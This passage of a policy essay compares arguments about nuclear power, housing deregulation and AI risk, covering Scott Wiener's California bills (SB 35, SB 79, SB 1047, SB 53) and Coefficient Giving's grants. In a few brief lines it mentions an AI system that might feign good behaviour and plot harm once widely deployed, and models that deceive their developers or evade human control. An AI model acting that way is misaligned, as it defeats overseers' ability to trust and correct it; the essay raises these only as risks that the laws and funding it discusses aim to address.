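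*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a 1975 study in which American regulators estimated the risk from reactors by considering separately the chances of damage to the core, a release of radiation from the containment, and illness or death among people exposed. Regulators moved away from the study in 1979, partly because the data on equipment were uncertain and it had overlooked causes such as earthquakes. If it was that hard to estimate the risk from machines that engineers could inspect, estimates of the risk from a superintelligence that nobody has built deserve much less trust. Those estimates range from Aaronson's 2 per cent to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

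### Does the argument need the Kelly rule?

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the Kelly rule is right only for someone with logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Someone who valued every extra dollar as much as the last would be correct to bet everything, since that gives the highest average winnings. Another reader replied that the rule can be justified without relying on utility, because over enough flips a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who stakes any other fraction. But that argument is little help with superintelligence, because humanity may not get many flips.

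Logarithmic utility would also rule out too much. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction means having zero, no benefit could justify even the smallest risk of it. Alexander points out that the first vaccination had some minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody. He obviously doesn't think doctors should have refused to try it, and he writes that it isn't "that you should never do this". So the Kelly rule can't be his actual principle. It illustrates the danger of ruin, but nobody can use it to decide how small a risk of extinction is acceptable.

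Ordinary expected value reasoning can justify disturbingly high risks of extinction. Suppose a technology would make the future *k* times as valuable if it worked, and that extinction is worth zero. Going ahead has the higher expected value whenever the risk of extinction is below 1 − 1/*k*. A technology that doubled the value of the future would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent, and one that multiplied it by ten would justify up to 90 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to bring enormous benefits could use this formula to defend almost any risk of extinction.

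Alexander can resist that conclusion without using logarithms. He could say that a world with ten times the wealth is not ten times as good, which is plausible for people who already live fairly well. He could also say that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, however good the average outcome. Or he could point out that the benefits will still be available later. If researchers can reduce the risk by waiting, then even someone who cares only about the average outcome should wait, provided that waiting isn't too dangerous or expensive.

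One reader thought the Kelly rule supports AI research, because developers can divide the work into many small bets and make bigger ones as the results come in. This approach works for any system whose failure would be limited, and it resembles the ceiling that Altman and Brockman proposed. It fails for a system that might escape human control, because developers can't keep the loss of human life small by building only part of the system.

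### The risks of waiting

Another reader turned Alexander's argument against him, writing that refusing to pursue a technology is the 100 per cent bet because refusal is absolute, while developers can proceed cautiously or quickly. That would be true of a permanent ban, but a society that pauses can change its mind later, as long as it survives the pause and can still build what it gave up. Some of the harm from delay will still be permanent, such as the deaths from coal smoke while reactors went unbuilt and the deaths of people whom a delayed AI might have cured.

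In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander weighs this problem using what he calls "fake numbers" for a 30-year pause. He gives humanity a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself with biological weapons in that time, 5 per cent with nuclear weapons and 5 per cent through some kind of social decline. He notes that together these are almost as high as his 20 per cent for AI. He still thinks the pause would probably do more good than harm, and he calls shorter pauses of about five years "no-brainers".

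By his numbers, a longer pause has to reduce the risk from AI by much more to be worthwhile. If the three other risks are independent, together they come to about 14 per cent over 30 years. A 30-year pause would therefore have to cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below 7 per cent to improve humanity's overall chance of survival. If the other risks are spread evenly over the period, a five-year pause would add only about 2.5 per cent, and would be worthwhile if it brought the risk from AI below 18 per cent. This comparison assumes that building AI immediately would remove all the other risks, which favours building it sooner.

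In July 2026 Alexander endorsed a plan that tries to balance the two kinds of risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which he has contributed. In it, the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips and raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human minds and spend roughly ten years using them to work on alignment. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040.

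Alexander gives several reasons not to stop for much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The forecasters expect China could hide about 1.5 per cent of its computing power, which might be enough to produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he also expects cheaper ways of building AI to make the controls ineffective eventually. These are reasons to use a pause well, and they put his position much closer to Altman and Brockman's rising ceiling than to the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues would accept. But he also says he supports pause activism, "nervously but committedly".

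### Everyone thinks their technology is special

Opponents of nuclear reactors also believed their case was an exception. Alexander concedes in *Introducing Plan A* that everyone who blocks a technology thinks they are justified, so a rule against doing it "unless it's justified" has no effect. He calls blocking technology "historically one of the worst possible bets". But he can't believe that people should never worry about any technology, however catastrophic it looks.

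Alexander's earlier post on Astral Codex Ten has a good answer to the crudest form of the objection. If Osama bin Laden were starting a laboratory for supervirus research, people could judge that particular case and stop him, even if fear of science had usually done more harm than science. Alexander worries that a faulty AI system, unlike a faulty airplane, might pretend to work well and plot to cause as much damage as possible once it was in wide use.

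He goes too far when he claims that all other technologies "fail in predictable and limited ways". Few people predicted that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, and the damage affected the whole planet. A safer claim is that other technologies have left people alive to discover the problem and respond, often by restricting the technology. Governments phased out the refrigerants and leaded gasoline, and took thalidomide away from pregnant women. So the history of technology includes successful restrictions as well as the mistakes over reactors, but most of the successes came after the harm was visible, and advocates of limits on AI want governments to act before then.

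A rule against risking unrecoverable loss would have allowed nuclear power in 1975 if meltdowns and waste were the only dangers, since people recovered even from Chernobyl. The spread of nuclear weapons is a harder case, because a civilian nuclear program could help a country build a bomb and so make nuclear war more likely. Comparisons of deaths per terawatt-hour leave out that risk.

By Alexander's own figures, even a small increase in the risk from nuclear weapons could offset the lives saved by replacing fossil fuels. He gives nuclear weapons a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity during a 30-year pause. If building many more reactors raised that to 5.5 per cent, the extra half a percentage point would amount to 40 million expected deaths. That is comparable with the 33 to 77 million people whom fossil-fuel electricity would kill over 30 years at Our World in Data's rates. Reactors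 probably don't add anything like that much risk, since most countries that have them don't have nuclear weapons. But supporters of nuclear power have to make that argument, because it isn't enough to say that reactor accidents are survivable.

Applying the targeted exception therefore requires someone to judge how likely an unrecoverable loss is. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that nuclear power's opponents would have put the odds about as high as Alexander does for AI, and they may have. The rule still makes the disagreement easier to examine, because it requires an opponent to explain how a technology could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Objections about cost, ugliness or ordinary accidents don't meet that requirement.

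### Critics who distrust both technologies

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, opposes both the rapid build-out of AI and the loosening of nuclear rules to power it. In a report the institute published in November 2025, Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI companies hope to get between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that companies and governments will try to close this gap by weakening safety standards.

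Guerra and Khlaaf defend two principles in particular. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. The second is that operators should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that puts both under review, but they say that nobody has produced a well-tested alternative. Aaronson's complaint about nuclear regulation is aimed at this way of thinking. If regulators can ask for less radiation whenever a plant has money to spare, they will see a reactor that is cheap enough to compete as one whose owners could have spent more on safety.

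Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licensing documents for reactors. They argue that a small mistake could be catastrophic, that writing a safety case is meant to make engineers work out why the plant is safe, and that giving the models sensitive nuclear data could help other countries build weapons. Aaronson says he finds it hard to understand critics who call GPT a defective product and also find it terrifying. Guerra and Khlaaf's report shows how someone can hold both views, since an unreliable tool is dangerous when people use it to license a nuclear plant.

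The AI Now Institute's policy page *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* urges federal policymakers to reject rapid nuclear expansion for AI companies. It calls AI technologies "untested and unproven" and expresses doubt that they will bring widespread benefits. Guerra and Khlaaf say the nuclear industry could speed up the move away from fossil fuels, and they worry that an accident caused by haste would permanently turn the public against it, so this isn't opposition to nuclear power under all circumstances.

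Alexander and Yudkowsky may agree with the institute that AI companies are moving too fast, but they disagree with it about nuclear power and about why AI is worrying. The institute wants evidence of safety and public benefit before either the nuclear or the AI industry expands. Alexander would accept another Chernobyl or two to get cheap, clean electricity, and Yudkowsky and Soares also want more reactors. All three fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, while the institute doubts that it works well enough to justify the risks of powering it.

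New nuclear plants can be awkward for these advocates, because a plant may power the data centers that train the models they fear. They can still support building it, since it could power homes and factories if governments restricted training. But the usual argument about replacing coal would not apply to a plant built only for an AI company that used all the plant's electricity to train larger models.

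## Scott Wiener: fewer obstacles to housing, new duties for AI developers

Alexander thinks housing rules have done the same kind of damage as nuclear regulation. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who won a seat in the California Senate in 2016, has spent years removing some of those rules, and he also wrote the state's main bills on frontier AI. A legislator has to specify who may build what, who can stop them and on what grounds, details an essayist can leave out when arguing that one technology needs freedom and another needs limits.

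### How the housing laws work

An apartment developer in California can follow every written rule and still fail to get approval. City officials may have discretion to reject the project, or may require a conditional use permit (special permission for a use that zoning does not automatically allow). The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) may also require a study of the project's effects, which opponents can challenge in court as inadequate.

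SB 35, which Wiener wrote in 2017, removes most of these obstacles for apartment projects on land in built-up areas. It applies in cities and counties that are behind on their state housing goals. Officials there may judge a project only by objective zoning and design standards, and CEQA review isn't required (Manji and Finnigan 2023, *Progress Implementing SB 35*). For a project of up to 150 homes, officials have 60 days to decide whether it qualifies and 90 days to finish any design review. For a larger project, the limits are 90 and 180 days. Under the text the California Legislature considered, a project counts as complying if officials don't point out a conflict with the standards in time. The law covers most of the state, since 95 per cent of cities and counties were behind on their goals in June 2019, according to California Local.

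Developers were slow to use SB 35 at first, with about 40 projects by the end of 2019. The total for 2018 to 2021 was 156 approved or pending projects with 18,215 homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023). Most of these projects reserve every home for people on lower incomes (Planetizen, 2023). The Abundance Network's *Scott Wiener for Congress* credits the law with the construction of over 18,000 affordable homes, but that figure counts proposals, including some that cities had not yet approved. California is short of millions of homes, so even building all 18,215 would fill less than 1 per cent of the gap.

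There is better evidence that SB 35 saves time. In San Francisco, nine projects that used it took a median of about four months to win approval, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024). From 2014 to 2017, the city approved only one similar project, which took more than a year. One project is a weak basis for comparison, but four months is also very fast for San Francisco. A 2023 state audit found that the city still took more than three years on average to approve new housing, longer than anywhere else in California. SB 35 therefore seems to have helped builders of subsidized housing a lot and most other builders much less.

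SB 35 speeds up approval of buildings that zoning already allows, while SB 79 (2025) requires cities in eight urban counties to allow apartment buildings near major transit stops, on any land zoned for homes or businesses. Within a quarter of a mile of the best-served stops, cities must allow buildings up to 75 feet tall and 120 homes per acre, according to CEQA Developments' *California Legislature Enacts SB 79 Expanding Housing Opportunities Near Public Transit* (2025). The *SB 79 Fact Sheet* (2025) from Senator Wiener's office argues that restrictive zoning in existing neighborhoods pushes development into sprawl, which adds traffic and pollution and uses up farmland.

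According to California YIMBY's *SB 79 Explained*, cities still decide on design, fees and permitting under the law, which affects under 1 per cent of the state's transit stops and requires 7 to 13 per cent of the homes in each project to be subsidized. But from January 2027, a city that rejects a qualifying project in a prosperous area faces immediate penalties, as the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 79 (Wiener, Scott), Housing Development* (2025) notes. The law is too new for anyone to know how many homes it will produce.

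Wiener needed eight years to pass the bill. Mother Jones reports that it cleared four of its six committees, and the Senate, by one vote each.

### What the AI bills require

Wiener took up AI in 2023, after meeting San Franciscans who worried that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, create bioweapons or go rogue, according to Mission Local. In 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which would have covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. It would also have covered new versions of such a model if the additional training was large and expensive enough.

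MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training with more than a hundredth of that number of operations, while SB 1047 would have allowed companies to train models of any size if they took precautions. The bill would not have covered any model that existed when lawmakers considered it in June 2024. The most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

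The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, they had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

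Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

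Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The new law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the training-cost test. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about new models, report serious incidents and comply with whistleblower protections.

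Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1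 million per violation.

### Permits and duties compared

Builders still need permits under Wiener's housing laws, but officials have much less power to deny them. His AI bills don't require developers to get a permit, but they do require them to take or disclose precautions.

| | Ordinary housing review | SB 35 and SB 79 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | The builder, often at officials' discretion | The builder, under mostly objective standards | Nobody, but developers have duties before training and release | Nobody |
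| Who can block? | Officials, or opponents through the courts | Officials, if a project breaks the standards | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Nobody under this law; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| Who is covered? | Most builders of apartments | Apartment builders in most cities (SB 35) or near major transit in eight counties (SB 79) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
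| What harm is in view? | Traffic, pollution and changes to a neighborhood | Housing shortages, high rents and sprawl | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Like the housing laws, SB 53 overrides local governments. It bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But Wiener opposes attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI while the federal government does nothing.

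The harms covered by Wiener's AI bills are much smaller than extinction. By Our World in Data's count, Chernobyl killed more than eight times the number of people in SB 53's definition, and Alexander thinks cheap nuclear power would have been worth another such accident. Wiener's thresholds are far too low if he cares only about unrecoverable loss. He may have chosen them because a law has to catch dangerous models while people can still respond, but an ordinary concern for public safety explains them at least as well.

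### Did SB 1047 repeat the mistakes of housing policy?

Someone who supports SB 35 might worry that SB 1047 would have created the same kind of obstacles for AI developers that SB 35 reduced for home builders. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an early draft that exempted developers from most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Developers had to decide this before training the model, but they couldn't test it until they had trained it. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

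The Chamber overstated the problem, because developers who could not claim the exemption could still train a model if they accepted the duties. But asking companies to certify something that did not exist yet was a flaw. The Assembly committee fixed it by removing the exemption and requiring every covered developer to assess the risks, which made the bill more coherent but also more demanding.

The committee's amendments then brought the bill much closer to a permit system. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before they could use or release a covered model. According to the same analysis, the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was true in the narrow sense that a private auditor would issue the certificate. But under this draft, a developer would still have been in much the same position as a builder waiting for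 a permit.

The final bill required annual audits but didn't require a company to obtain a certificate before releasing a model. The developer would decide first whether its model was safe enough, and the Attorney General could challenge that decision in court. Software has no equivalent of the neighbors who can challenge a housing project, and the bill didn't create one, because it didn't let members of the public sue over a developer's safety precautions.

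SB 1047 did give judges discretion similar to what Wiener had taken away from city planners. SB 35 replaces officials' opinions with rules that a builder can check in advance, such as a height limit. SB 1047 relied on phrases such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", which a judge might interpret differently from the company. A developer that misjudged the standard could owe at least $10 million for a first violation that caused harm, if the court imposed the maximum penalty.

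The case for discretion is stronger for AI than for housing. A city can measure a building, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Neighborhood character is also hard to measure, but a city can tolerate an ugly apartment block approved by mistake, while mistakenly releasing a dangerous model might kill many people. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such harm is.

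Newsom objected to SB 1047 for nearly the opposite reason. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when companies used them for basic functions. Smaller, specialized models, which the bill would have missed, might be just as dangerous. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was easy to check, but Newsom thought it was a poor measure of danger. A law based on how each model is used would meet his objection but require regulators to make many more individual judgments. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

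Wiener defended SB 1047 in the Assembly committee's analysis as a way to get AI's benefits in medicine, climate science and clean power without compromising safety. He said society had already seen what happens when new technologies grow unchecked. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster to help startups and researchers develop AI. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign site, Safe Secure AI, described the duties as self-assessments and noted that many developers already took similar precautions. That suggests the duties were affordable, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, since a company that takes precautions voluntarily doesn't risk a penalty if a court finds them inadequate. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that supporters would never get a better light-touch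 bill.

### How SB 53 avoids the problem

SB 53 gives critics much less to object to. Under the bill, the state does not approve a company's framework or decide whether its models are safe enough to release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, presents it as a way to write companies' existing commitments into law without making them liable for harms their models cause. Anthropic supported the bill, but several industry groups opposed it or asked for changes.

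The state can fine a large developer for breaking the framework of rules that the company largely writes for itself, for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for making materially false or misleading statements about its risks and precautions. The company can change its framework without the kind of prior approval that can delay an apartment building for years, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

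However, SB 53 might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Developers have to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) only if it causes death or injury. They must report some cases of a model deceiving them even if no one has been hurt, which might give a useful warning. But a duty to report damage within 15 days is not much protection if a model is about to do something irreversible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill while noting that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

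### Wiener's campaign for Congress

When Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, he went well beyond disclosure. His platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, calls for a federal regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks and steep fines. If a company repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, a court could stop its development work until it complied. The platform is partly a return to his original position, since he had asked for stronger rules in SB 1047 and accepted weaker ones in SB 53 after the veto. Critics who say that narrow rules tend to spread could still cite the move from SB 53 to this platform.

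Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals, wanted companies to get a federal license before they trained a model, according to Mission Local. Wiener would let them start training without one. Chakrabarti and another rival, Connie Chan, also supported a moratorium on data centers, which Wiener opposed. He would make data centers pay for additions to the electricity grid and give faster approval to those that run on clean energy. He kept to a fairly narrow target when he could have backed a broader campaign against AI infrastructure. We would expect this under both the targeted exception and the shared-ideology charge.

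In his AI platform, Wiener also says that good land-use planning can find sites for data centers without getting in the way of the millions of new homes California needs. When Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, Wiener listed building those homes first among his future work in his victory statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. He also said that people, not massive corporations, should decide what works for the country, "including on AI".

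Wiener won although Nancy Pelosi, whose seat he will take, had endorsed Chan. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of his AI policies, because Chakrabarti and Chan wanted to regulate AI too, and Wiener also campaigned on health care, the cost of living and opposition to President Trump.

### What his case says about the two readings

Wiener wants apartments near transit because he thinks they will lower rents and reduce traffic and pollution. According to Mother Jones, supporters of denser housing also hope it will add voters who give Democrats more power in Congress. His concerns about AI include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, unemployment, deepfakes and the power of large companies. None of his stated reasons involve posthumans or distant galaxies. Torres's narrower definition requires someone to want a posthuman species, and nothing in Wiener's bills or platform suggests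 that he does.

Some of his allies are closer to the movements Torres criticizes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, was one of SB 1047's three sponsors, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has supported both YIMBY groups and AI safety. Wiener may have learned some of his arguments about AI from people whose aims differ from his. But he wrote SB 35 six years before he began working on AI, so his support for housing doesn't seem to come from his views on superintelligence. The prospect of more public involvement in AI development attracted another sponsor, Economic Security California Action.

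Wiener is also a poor example of someone who supports every technology except AI. He wrote California's net neutrality law, which makes internet providers treat all websites equally, and he wants to tax companies that profit from AI and ban infinite scrolling aimed at children. He may simply believe that housing has too many rules and large technology companies have too few. He could hold both views without being a transhumanist or favoring technology in general.

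One politician can't show how common such views are, especially one from San Francisco, where both the YIMBY movement and the AI industry are strong. His colleagues' votes are slightly better evidence. On 12 September 2025, 21 of California's 40 state senators voted for SB 79. The next day, 29 voted for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At least ten senators, including Wiener, must therefore have voted for both. Newsom also signed both bills. It's unlikely that all these supporters were transhumanists, but party loyalty and political bargains probably influenced some of the votes, and SB 53 required so little of developers that a senator could support it without being very worried about AI.

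## Coefficient Giving: one funder for economic growth and AI safety

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, funds both causes that Wiener took up. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described itself as the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement and said its grantees had led the campaigns for laws including Wiener's SB 79. It has also funded AI safety since 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously.

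Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving worked mainly as their outsourced staff for most of its history, according to its own account, *The Story Behind Our New Name*. It now also advises other donors. They supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Good Ventures also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare.

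### The Abundance and Growth Fund

In March 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) promised at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. Alexander Berger is the foundation's chief executive, and Otis Reid leads its work on global health and wellbeing. Good Ventures committed $60 million, which other private donors matched. Patrick Collison, who helped launch progress studies, also contributed.

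Berger and Reid argue that new ideas drive long-run growth because many people can use the same idea at once. They cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns $14.40 to society. But a discovery does little good until people can turn it into something useful, and they believe that regulation, even when well intentioned, increasingly hinders this. Zoning keeps people out of the most productive cities, and environmental reviews delay green energy. The agencies that fund American science burden researchers with paperwork and prefer safe projects to ambitious ones.

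The fund took over programs in housing and science policy that had given about $47 million since 2015. It has since added energy, clinical trials and state capacity (governments' ability to achieve their goals). It mostly supports campaigns and research aimed at changing policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund*. On clinical trials, for example, it wants quicker approval so that new drugs reach patients sooner and cost less, "without compromising safety or efficacy".

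One of the foundation's housing grantees, Open New York, helped pass City of Yes, the largest change to New York's zoning since 1961. City planners expect the reform to produce 80,000 homes over 15 years, though New York needs hundreds of thousands. In science policy, the foundation helped start the Institute for Progress (IFP) with $2.2 million in October 2021. The foundation expected IFP's work to help several of its programs, including those on immigration policy and scientific research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*. It later gave IFP another $9.3 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support 2023*.

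The new fund made a smaller science grant of $1.1 million to Convergent Research in May 2025. Longterm Wiki, which copies the foundation's grants database, describes it as a group that launches large scientific institutions to pursue particular technical goals and share the results.

### Spending on AI safety

The fund is small compared with the foundation's work on AI. The figures for AI and biosecurity below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the last row is the fund's $120 million divided evenly over three years.

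| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | Not yet launched | About $40 million | About $40 million |

The AI figures cover technical research, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside tally, puts the 2025 total somewhat higher, at $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, another large funder.

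In his letter of March 2026, chief executive Berger warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is hurrying mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because safety organizations need time to expand before an expected wave of new donations.

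Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will research alignment. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, will get $68 million over three. These grants pay for research and don't restrict what anyone builds. The foundation also funds AI policy work and wants safeguards in place while there is still time, but its public case for this spending doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence. It therefore has less to explain than Yudkowsky and Soares do, since a funder can want faster growth and better safety research without a rule for which technologies to prohibit.

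### How the foundation chooses

The foundation compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much difference more money would make. It also looks for problems that markets and governments neglect, and finds one in each of these causes. Companies can't collect most of the benefits of basic research, so they do too little of it. People who would move to a city if it had more homes can't vote there. An AI company that makes its models more capable earns the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, so it has too little reason to spend on safety.

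This argument for AI safety is broader than the argument from unrecoverable loss, because it would justify some spending on safety even if the worst an AI could do were to shut down a power grid for a week. It also explains why the foundation can regard growth and AI safety as similar problems, since in both cases the people making decisions ignore the effects on everyone else.

The foundation measures the two kinds of grant differently. It compares growth and health grants using a common unit, the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In 2025 Berger said each dollar granted had to produce about 2,100 of these units. He valued an extra home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, because it raises incomes, lowers carbon emissions and may help innovation. A housing grant therefore meets this threshold if it leads to one additional home for roughly every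 $200 granted.

No builder could meet that standard, but a campaign that changes a whole city's rules might. The foundation gave almost $27 million to housing groups in the decade before the fund. At $200 a home, those grants would need to produce about 135,000 homes that would not otherwise exist. The foundation expects City of Yes and SB 79 to enable hundreds of thousands of homes. But some of those homes may never be built, and other campaigners deserve part of the credit, so it's hard to tell whether the grants met the standard.

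The foundation doesn't rely on this kind of calculation when the goal is to make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can observe how much a grant has reduced the chance of an engineered pandemic, so staff choose intermediate goals and rank proposals against one another. A modest housing grant may therefore have a more explicit numerical justification than $160 million for alignment research. But the housing numbers are less reliable than they seem, because they depend on a guess about what would have happened without the grant.

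Both kinds of grant share an aim, which Berger describes as helping others as much as possible with the resources available. In principle, the foundation would shift money between causes until an extra dollar did equal good in each. Berger writes that it has tried to do this within causes and "sometimes" across them, and that it still faces hard decisions about how to divide its budget between worldviews.

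The foundation calls its approach worldview diversification, which Jeremy Klemin listed in its December 2025 newsletter among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. The foundation divides its money among several plausible sets of beliefs about ethics and the world, in case any one of them is wrong. A donor who gives great weight to future generations might spend everything on preventing extinction, while one who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer cheaper homes or malaria nets. The foundation can fund both without deciding which donor is right, so it has a shared aim but no single ethical theory for ranking a housing grant against an AI grant.

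### Objections from effective altruists

Some effective altruists doubted that the fund was a good use of money. When it launched, one complained that the announcement explained why growth was promising but not why it was better than the foundation's other causes. Another thought a return of $14.40 on the dollar in the United States was very unlikely to match that of the best global health charities.

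Berger's reply partly confirmed their doubts. The foundation estimates that a dollar of ordinary science funding does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. That is only a thirtieth of what the foundation requires of a grant, so the fund can't succeed just by paying for more research. It has to find much more effective projects, perhaps ones that improve how a government agency spends a much larger budget. Berger thought it sometimes could, but he also called skepticism reasonable.

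Others asked why a movement that began with global poverty should try to raise incomes in one of the world's richest countries. Berger answered that research done there eventually benefits everyone, though often only after decades, and that the foundation discounts the benefits for the delay. He also said Good Ventures' spending in this area would rise only from about $15 million to $20 million a year. The rest came from donors whose money the foundation couldn't simply move to another cause. This answers the charge that the fund takes money from the poor well, but one critic was more worried about how much of managers' attention it would take. The foundation itself says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work.

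Some objections were political. One effective altruist thought it unwise for the foundation to sponsor Abundance 2025, a conference in Washington, because of a conservative speaker the organizers had invited. A defender of the sponsorship replied that anyone who wants to change American policy has to work with people from both parties.

The objection closest to the concerns of AI risk advocates was that faster science may no longer be good for the world. The critic who raised it wanted the foundation to promote differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A fund that speeds up all science might also bring forward the next dangerous discovery. Matt Clancy, who leads the fund, has included such dangers in his model of the returns to science. But under its published criteria, the fund judges grants mainly on whether they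 would raise incomes and improve health.

### Electricity for data centers

The foundation's aims conflict more directly over electricity. Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, like new nuclear plants, could give AI companies more electricity to train larger models.

The fund's published criteria don't address this conflict. In its guidance for applicants, the fund favors reforms that make energy infrastructure quicker and cheaper to build, and its main page gives the goal as "abundant clean energy." Neither page mentions data centers or requires applicants to consider who will use the electricity.

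The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that the abundance movement's agenda gives large AI companies a convenient justification for using more energy. In The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis accuses abundance liberals of being too close to the AI industry. In a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas replied that developers have little trouble building data centers and don't need a YIMBY-style movement to help them.

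If Demsas is right, easier permits would mostly benefit other users of electricity, and the foundation has little to worry about. But if a power shortage is slowing AI companies, the fund could be removing an obstacle that gives safety researchers more time. The foundation could still reasonably decide that keeping electricity scarce for everyone is a bad way to restrain a few companies. That decision would be easier to judge if the foundation explained it.

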